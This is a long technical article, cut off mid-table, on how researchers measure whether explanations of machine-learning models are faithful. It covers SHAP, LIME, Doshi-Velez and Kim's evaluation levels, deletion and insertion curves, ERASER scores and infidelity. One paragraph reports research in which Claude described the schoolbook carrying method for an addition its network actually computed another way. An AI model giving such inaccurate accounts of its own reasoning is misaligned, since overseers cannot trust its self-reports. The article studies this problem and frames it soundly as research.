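# Functional proxies for descriptive accuracy: measuring how faithfully an interpretation captures what a model has learned

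## What an interpretation of a trained model is and how it can be wrong

An interpretation, or explanation, of a machine-learning model is a simplified account of what the model has learned or of why it gave a particular output. Scientists use interpretations to find out which patterns in their data a model has picked up, and auditors use them to check whether a model treats some group of people unfairly. Both uses fail if the interpretation misdescribes the model. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines descriptive accuracy as the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned. Researchers who study explanations of single outputs, above all in language processing, mostly call nearly the same quality "faithfulness". Nobody can measure this quality directly in a complex model, so researchers instead compute functional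 proxies, which are formulas that stand in for the quality of an explanation and need no human subjects.

### Models simple enough to read, and models that need explaining

A trained model is a function $f$. It takes a list of $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as a patient's age or the presence of a word in an email, and returns a score $f(x)$, such as a predicted risk of death or the probability that the email is spam. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fit a collection of examples. No programmer writes down the resulting rule, and in a large neural network it exists only as the joint effect of billions of parameters.

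Some models are small enough to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so each weight is the amount the score changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Rule lists can be even shorter. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one with three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. It predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in US courts and needs more than 130 inputs.

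Other models need a separate explanation after training. Murdoch and colleagues call this post hoc interpretation, in which a method extracts some account of what the model learned without changing it. They see a common trade-off, in which readable models yield accurate descriptions but can predict less well on complex data. Rudin thinks this trade-off is largely a myth for tables of meaningful features, but grants that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision. Post hoc explanations are therefore hard to avoid.

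Rudin argues that any explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that reproduced everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. This argument doesn't show how large the error is or where it falls. Models that are supposed to be readable without a separate explanation deserve some suspicion too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside many language models that some researchers took as a record of which words mattered, until later work cast doubt on that reading.

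### Attributions and rationales

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its importance to the output. A rationale identifies a set of features as important, without scoring them. Language models can also produce free-text explanations, including the step-by-step reasoning they write before an answer.

An attribution and a rationale can differ on the same output without either being wrong. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu et al., 2020) gives the example of a program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. A rationale that lists the smallest set of words sufficient for that score contains only "nice". An attribution using Shapley values, the method behind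 SHAP, assigns 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", because the review would still have scored 0.6 without "nice".

Two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, come up often in this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of one input by randomly removing parts of it, such as by deleting words or greying out image patches, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original input most heavily. The weights of that linear model are the attribution. They describe the original model only near that input, and if the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear account may not exist.

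Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the change in the model's output. The calculation starts from a reference input that stands for knowing nothing about the features. It switches the features to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.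 The resulting attributions have the summation property, meaning that they add up to the output minus its reference value.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, once we define what it means for a feature to be missing, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three requirements. The attributions and a baseline value must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature must never lose credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. Exact calculation generally takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP programs either estimate the values or exploit the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

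### Fitting the world, fitting the model, convincing people

Predictive accuracy is how well a model fits the world. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation fits the model, and plausibility is how convincing people find the interpretation. One can be high while another is low, as a medical case shows.

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. One readable model learned that asthma lowers the risk. The project then rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with an additive model, which sums one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. On records of 14,199 patients, it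 ranked patients by risk slightly better than random forests, which combine many decision trees and are far harder to read (0.857 versus 0.846, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking). The additive model also had a term that lowered the predicted risk for asthmatics.

The records did contain that pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model therefore fits the records but is wrong about how an asthmatic would fare without that care, which is what the hospital needs to know. The asthma term is part of the sum that the model computes, so the interpretation is exactly right, even though it looks absurd to a doctor.

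A reviewer who graded interpretations by how sensible they look would prefer one that left out asthma, even though it would describe the model less accurately and hide a dangerous fault. Because this interpretation showed the fault, Caruana and colleagues could propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand.

### Two toy models with the same attributions

Suppose two models each take three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are either 0 or 1. The OR model scores $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is 1 if at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1. The AND model scores $x_1 x_2$, which is 1 only if both are 1. Neither model uses $x_3$. The input to explain is $(1,1,1)$ and the reference is $(0,0,0)$. Both models score 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, so each model's attributions divide a difference of 1 among the features.

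Now switch the features from 0 to 1 one at a time. If $x_1$ goes first, the OR model jumps to 1 at once and $x_2$ adds nothing when its turn comes. The AND model stays at 0 until $x_2$ joins, and $x_2$ collects the whole point. Three features have six possible orders:

| Order of switching | OR model: gains from ($x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$) | AND model: gains from ($x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
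| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Adding $x_1$ raises the score by 1 when it comes before $x_2$ in the OR model and when it comes after $x_2$ in the AND model. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so $x_1$ averages 0.5 in both models, and so does $x_2$. The feature $x_3$ never changes the score, so it gets 0.

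The usual formula for Shapley values reaches the same result by grouping the orders according to the set $S$ of features already switched on when feature $i$ has its turn:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ are 1 and the rest are 0. With $d = 3$, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when it holds one feature and 1/3 when it holds two. In the OR model, adding $x_1$ raises the score by 1 when $S$ is empty or contains only $x_3$, so the fractions add up to 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. In the AND model, adding $x_1$ raises the score by 1 when $S$ is $\{x_2\}$ or $\{x_2, x_3\}$, so they add up to 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.

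If $x_1$ is set back to 0, the OR model still scores 1 while the AND model drops to 0, even though their Shapley values are identical. Camburu and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell from Shapley values alone whether a model needs both features or could do without one of them. Rationales can distinguish the two models, because the smallest sufficient set for the AND model is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, whereas the OR model has two such sets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. But many methods return only one set, and a reader who sees just $\{x_1\}$ will not learn that $x_2$ would also have been sufficient.

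The tie follows from how Shapley values work. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites them as a sum over AND and OR interactions, with each interaction's effect divided evenly among its features. People seem to find this even split natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small AND-type decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a risk score from 20 to 80. The most common choice was to divide the 60-point increase equally between the two symptoms.

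Lundberg and colleagues also acknowledge that one number per feature cannot directly represent an interaction, and they propose a version of SHAP that scores pairs. This version distinguishes the toy models. It gives the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of −1 in the OR model, where the features duplicate each other, and +1 in the AND model, where neither has an effect alone.

The attributions also depend on the choice of reference. With $(1,0,0)$ as the reference, the AND model's attributions become $(0,1,0)$ and the OR model's become $(0,0,0)$, because the OR model's score is already 1 at the new reference. Sarpong and Commey vary the reference for a two-feature product in the same way and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

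### Why nobody can look up the right interpretation

The toy models' formulas are known, so anyone can compare $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ with them and see what it leaves out. For a network trained on data, the only such formula is the network itself.

Human judges cannot establish whether an interpretation accurately describes a trained model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an interpretation would not need one, so human ratings measure plausibility. Lundberg and Lee did compare SHAP with volunteers' explanations, but they used scoring rules small enough for the volunteers to understand fully.

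Asking a language model how it reached its answer is no more reliable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path approximates the sum while another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They could catch the mismatch because they had traced the network's internal activity. The tracing took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, and it captured only a fraction of the computation.

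Researchers can check whether an explanation reproduces a model's outputs, but a match is weak evidence that the explanation describes how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a second model that relies on race could imitate the predictions fairly well. Someone who used the second model to explain a defendant's score would say that the score was based on race, although the original model never used race.

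Knowing a model completely may not be enough to settle on one interpretation. The four-line film-review program, for example, has two defensible ones. Researchers therefore measure consequences that a good interpretation should have, such as a change in the score when they remove the features it names. In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) compared feature-importance rankings on 25 datasets. They did not know the true ranking for any dataset, so they scored the ranking methods on quantities they could compute without it.

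## The 2017 proposal to evaluate explanations without human subjects

Liu and Udell call their two quantities functional proxies and credit the concept to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), where the proxies stood for how well a person can understand a model. Liu and Udell instead use them to stand for how well an interpretation fits the model.

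### Two habits and what they left open

In 2017 researchers had no agreed way to decide whether a model was interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two common approaches. Some researchers tried a system in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and concluded that if it was useful, it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable and then wrote algorithms to find the best model within it. Popular classes included rule lists and sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero.

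Both habits rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that this left too many questions unanswered, though they did not think it unreasonable, since explanations are for human beings and the judges were human beings. The label "interpretable" can cover a list of three rules or a list of three hundred. Counting features allows some comparisons, but not between a model that uses few features and one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples that the model matches new cases against. Neither habit shows whether a doctor and a geneticist need the same kind of explanation.

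### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if its workings can be explained to people in words or pictures they can understand. They don't think every system needs to be interpretable. Machines that sort letters by postal code and systems that keep aircraft from colliding both work without explanations of their output. People accept this where mistakes do little harm, or where long study and practical use have given them enough reason to trust the system.

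The need arises, in their view, when people formulate a problem incompletely, so that the system's objective and tests leave out something they want. Developers might optimise a clinical system for cholesterol control, for example, and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. A lender may want a fair model without being able to list every form of unfairness in advance, and engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the formulation left out, as the readable asthma term did in the pneumonia model.

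Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and reason with the result, but they can't do this for a consideration that nobody included. Where researchers have a formal definition of what they want, as they do for some kinds of privacy and fairness, they can test for it directly and need no explanation.

On this account, people turn to explanations because no formula captures everything they care about. That makes any automatic score for explanations a little awkward, since the score is also a formula.

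### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. To test a system that gives students hints on their homework, researchers would check whether the students do better on a later test. If the system is meant for specialists, such as doctors making diagnoses, they must take part in the study, though they may do only part of the task to save time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by humans. These studies give strong evidence because they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose, but they are expensive and hard to design well.

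Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people, using a simplified task that lay volunteers can do. In forward simulation, a volunteer sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In other experiments, volunteers might choose the better of two explanations or work out what change to the input would produce a different output. These experiments suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time.

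Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal definition of interpretability and use it as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. For example, they might show that a new method produces sparser models than other methods. This is much easier than running even a simple human experiment, which takes money, time and usually the approval of an ethics board.

### When a proxy is allowed

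Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once somebody has validated a class of models or a regulariser with people. A regulariser is a penalty that pushes training towards models of a preferred form. For a linear model with weights $w$, a penalty on the number of features gives the training objective

$$\min_w \; \sum_{n} \ell\bigl(f_w(x^{(n)}),\, y^{(n)}\bigr) + \lambda \,\lVert w \rVert_0$$

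Here $\ell$ measures the error on training example $n$, $\lVert w \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up to remove a feature. The count changes in jumps, so the usual method, gradient descent, does not work on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once researchers have chosen a proxy, they are left with an optimisation problem like this one. The mathematics can be difficult, but solving the problem does not show whether the proxy was a good choice.

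They give two examples of legitimate experiments. A researcher may improve the predictions of a type of model that is already known to be interpretable, provided that someone has run human experiments on that type. Or a researcher may show that a method does better on a regulariser such as sparsity, provided that someone has shown with people that the regulariser is appropriate. They also allow researchers to skip the human study when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical, although the proxy then remains untested.

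The two conditions are easy to confuse. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention that people have considered decision trees interpretable in many situations. A textbook chapter, *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, suggests that if end users are known to understand decision trees, a tree's depth can serve as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, with shorter trees scoring higher. But a study showing that people understand trees would validate only the class, and the score also assumes that a tree of depth three serves people better than one of depth four. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, adds that scoring trees by size also requires that they keep a reasonable level of predictive power. Otherwise the highest score would go to a tree with no branches, which makes the same prediction for every input.

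A smaller model also may not always be better for the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves suggest that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

### Connecting the proxies to real tasks

The three levels are of little use in isolation, because a proxy earns its place by predicting what would happen in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore pose three open questions:

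1. Which proxies are best for which real-world applications?
2. What must researchers consider when they design a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one?
3. What must they consider when they characterise proxies for the quality of an explanation?

Their suggested way forward is to collect data. Imagine a matrix with a row for each real-world task and a column for each method, where each entry records how well the method worked on the task. One entry might record how well decision trees of depth less than 4 helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Researchers could then factorise the matrix, which means approximating each entry $M_{ij}$ by a sum of a few products:

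$$M_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{ik}\, v_{jk}$$

The number $u_{ik}$ can be read as how much quality $k$ matters for task $i$, and $v_{jk}$ as how much of that quality method $j$ has. Suppose there are two qualities, speed of reading and level of detail, with weights of (0.9, 0.1) for a bedside decision and (0.1, 0.9) for the study of a large genetic dataset. A short decision tree with values of (0.9, 0.2) then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 for the bedside decision, but only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 for the genetic study. Online shops use the same technique to predict, from other customers' ratings, whether a customer will like a product. Here it would predict which methods are promising for a task before anyone has tried them on it.

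The factorisation would produce unlabelled numerical factors, so researchers would have to guess what each one means and then test the guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer some starting hypotheses. Tasks may differ in whether the user wants to understand the whole model or a single decision, how much time and expertise the user has, and which part of the problem is incomplete and how severely. By these criteria, preventing a medical error at the bedside resembles moderating social media posts, since both require a quick decision about one case.

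They propose describing methods by the "cognitive chunks", or basic units, of their explanations. A chunk may be a raw feature, a meaningful group such as "neurological disorder", or a prototype. Explanations can differ in the form and number of their chunks, whether they build larger chunks from smaller ones, how they combine chunks, and how they present uncertainty. Sparsity measures only the number of chunks, which is hard to compare across methods because one prototype can hold far more information than one feature.

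Filling the matrix would be very expensive because every entry requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped for shared collections of tasks, with domain experts available to judge the results, and for cheaper experiments with lay people to test the hypotheses first. Nine years later, Sarpong and Commey still describe application-grounded evaluations of feature attributions as rare, so most entries for those methods would be blank.

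Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, supported the search for such factors but warned that the results would be biased unless the matrix represented methods, applications and measures evenly. Even representation is unlikely because journals and conferences favour methods with top results, other researchers imitate those methods, and the data fill up with variations on early high scorers. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, suggest a more direct route, in which designers ask users what kind of explanation they need and then try to build a method that provides it. Chemists who classify molecules, for example, often look for the relevant part of a molecule's structure. Their approach avoids the work of building the matrix, but it works only where users already have a rough idea of what they want.

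While these questions remain open, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the type of evaluation they use. Researchers who claim that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If they claim only to have found a better way of optimising sparse models, they need only report sparsity. The rule allows proxies as long as nobody presents a result about the proxy as a result about people.

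### A sparse explanation can be wrong

Sparsity and tree depth measure the size of an explanation. This made sense for the models Doshi-Velez and Kim mostly had in mind, such as sparse linear models and rule lists. Those models are their own explanations, so the explanation is always accurate and the only open question is how easily people can read it. A post hoc explanation, however, can be easy to read and still be false.

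Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if at least two of three things are true: the applicant has a high income, has missed no payments and has a steady job. The bank also records whether the applicant has a phone contract, which the model ignores. Four yes-or-no facts make 16 possible applicants. Here are four explanations that somebody might offer, with the number of applicants for whom each one gives the same answer as the model:

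| Explanation | Features used | Matches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if at least two of income, payments and job are good | 3 | 16 of 16 |
| Approve if income is high | 1 | 12 of 16 |
| Approve if there is a phone contract | 1 | 8 of 16 |
| Approve everyone | 0 | 8 of 16 |

Ranking by sparsity puts the only correct explanation last and "approve everyone" first. It also ties the income rule, a crude simplification, with the phone rule, which is false. Honegger remarks that it is trivial to produce an easily understood explanation that has no connection to the prediction.

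Fidelity is an equally poor proxy for readability. For a model with 30 yes-or-no features, a table listing its decision for every possible applicant would match the model perfectly but be more than a billion lines long.

Validating sparsity with people would not necessarily help. In a forward simulation experiment, volunteers who read models consisting of a single rule would predict the outputs almost perfectly, and the researchers would conclude that shorter explanations are better. But that result would apply only to models that people read directly. A separate explanation can be short and false, and a volunteer who relied on the phone rule to predict the bank's decisions would be right only half the time.

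### How the meaning changed

In November 2017, Herman was already distinguishing descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation fits the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that fit to suit the user. Herman worried that user studies would reward the persuasive kind, because users with mistaken beliefs about a model may prefer an explanation that matches those beliefs over a faithful one.

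Herman therefore proposed producing explanations in two steps. Researchers might first fit a decision tree of depth 40 to the model's outputs, then prune it to depth 10 so that people can read it. They could evaluate the first step without human subjects, using a functional metric such as the average squared difference between the tree's outputs and the model's. This metric measures the tree's fidelity to the model, whereas the functional measures in Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper were proxies for interpretability.

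Later authors kept the 2017 label and increasingly applied it to tests of explanation methods. Honegger's 2018 thesis explained the three levels using tree depth and sparsity as examples, but then used the functional level to test whether methods such as LIME and SHAP explain their cases consistently. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, illustrates functionally-grounded evaluation with an experiment on handwritten digits. Researchers masked the features that an attribution method had identified as important and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost. That loss depends on what the classifier uses, and would be the same even if nobody could understand the attribution. In the same year, Liu and Udell defined functional proxies as formalised definitions of descriptive accuracy.

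The most likely reason for the change is that later writers kept only one of the two criteria that defined Doshi-Velez and Kim's functional level. They dropped the formal definition of interpretability and kept the absence of human subjects, a criterion that fidelity scores also satisfy. In 2026 Sarpong and Commey summarised the level as "model-internal, no human required", which describes a masking test better than it describes a count of features.

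Doshi-Velez later co-wrote a survey, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), that separates the two meanings again by treating fidelity and compactness as different properties with different formulas. Fidelity concerns the model's decision process, while compactness concerns the reader's effort, although in practice its formulas measure size. The two often conflict, and the right balance depends on the use. A loan applicant who plans to act on an explanation needs a short list with no false items. A scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept a long list with some false leads, because missing a real one would be worse. Subhash and colleagues suggest using such properties to select promising methods before running user studies, a more modest aim than replacing those studies.

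Automatic measures of explanations now focus mainly on fidelity. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, of which 18 measure fidelity directly and three more do so in part. They list conciseness as a separate goal. The older kind of proxy also persists, as 51 of the publications propose some measure of an explanation's size.

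Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate proxies with people. This makes sense when a proxy stands for human understanding, but much less sense when it stands for fidelity, because people's ratings measure plausibility. To check a fidelity score, researchers need some independent knowledge of what the model does. A score that passes this check still doesn't show whether the explanation helps anyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which even fully correct explanations did not guarantee that people could predict a model's outputs.

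Most researchers do not run such experiments. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 76% demonstrated or discussed some concrete practical benefit, and 11% included a user study. Some benefits can be shown without a user study, but the gap between the last two figures is wide enough to suggest that many papers break the rule about matching claims to evaluations. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat the value of each automatic score as a hypothesis and test it on a particular task with the people who do that task.

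## Scores based on removing or changing inputs

If an explanation correctly identifies the features a model relied on, removing them should change the model's output. Removal scores test this by altering the input, running the model again and measuring the change. These scores came into wide use after about 2015, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave a good reason to prefer them to human judgement. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that highlights the road would then be correct, but it would score lower if researchers compared it with a hand-drawn box around the car.

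### Deleting an image piece by piece

A heatmap is an attribution for an image, with one number per pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a general procedure for scoring heatmaps:

1. Divide the image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the patches by their importance in the heatmap.
2. Replace the most important patch with random colours, run the classifier on the altered image, and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
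3. Replace the next patch as well, record the score again, and continue for $L$ patches.

If the heatmap is good, the classifier's score should fall quickly. On a graph of the score against the number of replaced patches, a quick fall leaves a large area between the curve and the original score. This is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Bigl[f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr] \right\rangle$$

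Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 patches, or 15.7% of each image, with random colours in 5,040 images from each of three collections. They repeated this ten times to even out the effect of the colours. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced the best heatmaps on all three collections. It passes the output score backwards through the network and divides all of it among the pixels. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, but they argued that it had no unfair advantage because a heatmap's score depends only on how it ranks the pixels, not on LRP's rule for dividing the output.

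Gradient heatmaps, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, did worse than a random ranking on one image collection. The classifier had learned from a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suspected that its gradients were unreliable on images unlike its training data. The same suspicion could apply to any image with patches of random colour.

The toy models from the first section show how to read an AOPC value. The OR model scores $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the AND model scores $x_1 x_2$, the input is $(1,1,1)$, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. If an explanation ranks the features $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the AND model's score goes from 1 to 0 at the first removal and stays there, so its AOPC is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The OR model's score falls only at the second removal, so its AOPC is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. No ranking does better for either model.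 A bad explanation of the AND model that puts the unused $x_3$ first also gets 0.5, the same as a perfect explanation of the OR model. AOPC is therefore useful for comparing explanations of the same output, but its size alone doesn't show whether an explanation is good.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues turned the procedure into a pair of scores that are now standard for images. For deletion, they set pixels to zero in order of importance until the image is blank. For insertion, they start with a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels, again with the most important first. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the classifier's average output over the $N$ steps:

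$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\bigr), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\bigr)$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The deletion score gives nearly the same information as AOPC, since it averages the output while AOPC averages the drop in output.

The two scores use different replacements for practical reasons. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image because, on a plain background, the sharp edges of an oval region might make it look like a balloon to the classifier, whatever the pixels inside it showed. For deletion they use constant patches, even though their sharp edges can create the same kind of false evidence, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

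Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores to evaluate their own method, RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and rates each pixel by the classifier's average score when that pixel is visible. On the network ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. They said the scores were better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, an older network, and thought this natural because ResNet50 classifies images better. Only their insertion results support this, since all four methods they tested had better deletion scores on VGG16. This is another sign that the scores cannot be used to compare models.

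Insertion and deletion also test the model on different kinds of images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas the paper's insertion test starts from a black image, far from the original. Spread-out heatmaps tend to score well on insertion. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency and does not rank methods by insertion alone.

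### Dropping or keeping a rationale

A rationale has no ranking, so researchers remove it all at once. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a pair of scores for this along with seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. Agreement with the human markings measures plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues compare the model's probability for its predicted class before and after a removal:

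$$\text{Comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

$R$ is the rationale, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without it, and $x_R$ is the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model's confidence should drop without the features that mattered. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the model should produce much the same output from the rationale alone.

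Here are both scores for four rationales of the toy models at $(1,1,1)$:

| Rationale | OR: comprehensiveness | OR: sufficiency | AND: comprehensiveness | AND: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 1 (best) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 0 (best) |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0 (worst) | 1 (worst) | 0 (worst) | 1 (worst) |
| $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ | 1 (best) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 0 (best) |

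In the OR model, removing $x_1$ does not change the output because $x_2$ is still there, so $\{x_1\}$ looks as irrelevant as $\{x_3\}$ on comprehensiveness alone. In the AND model, $x_1$ has no effect by itself, so $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ have the same sufficiency score.

The two scores are more informative together. For the rationale $\{x_1\}$, the model has a backup if both scores are zero, and needs both $x_1$ and something else if both are one. The two models have the same Shapley values, so those values can't distinguish them.

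As the last row shows, a rationale that lists the whole input always has a perfect sufficiency of 0, and its comprehensiveness is as high as removing everything can make it. Comparisons therefore make sense only between rationales of similar size. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words as rationales and average the scores.

The film-review program from the first section gives intermediate values. Its example review scored 0.7 for "nice" and would have scored 0.6 for "good" alone. The rationale "nice" has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.1, even though "nice" alone triggered the rule that produced the score. Adding "good" to the rationale raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that the rationale is wrong, or that it is right but the model could have produced nearly the same output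 from the remaining input.

### Testing the numbers in an attribution

All the scores so far depend on which features an explanation names or how it ranks them. If somebody multiplied every number in an attribution by ten, they would not change. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests the sizes of the numbers:

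$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$I$ is a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input, and $\phi$ is the attribution. For features that go from 1 to 0, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Infidelity is the squared difference between the predicted drop in the model's output, $I^{\top}\phi$, and the actual drop, averaged over many changes. Lower values are better.

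The result depends heavily on the changes the researcher chooses. Both toy models have the Shapley values $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Suppose that the researcher removes one feature at a time, each equally often. When $x_1$ goes, these values predict a drop of 0.5. The AND model's output really drops by 1 and the OR model's by 0, so the squared error is 0.25 in both cases. The same happens with $x_2$, and there is no error for $x_3$, so the infidelity is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, for both models. Other attributions would do better:

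| What the researcher removes | Best attribution for the OR model | Best attribution for the AND model |
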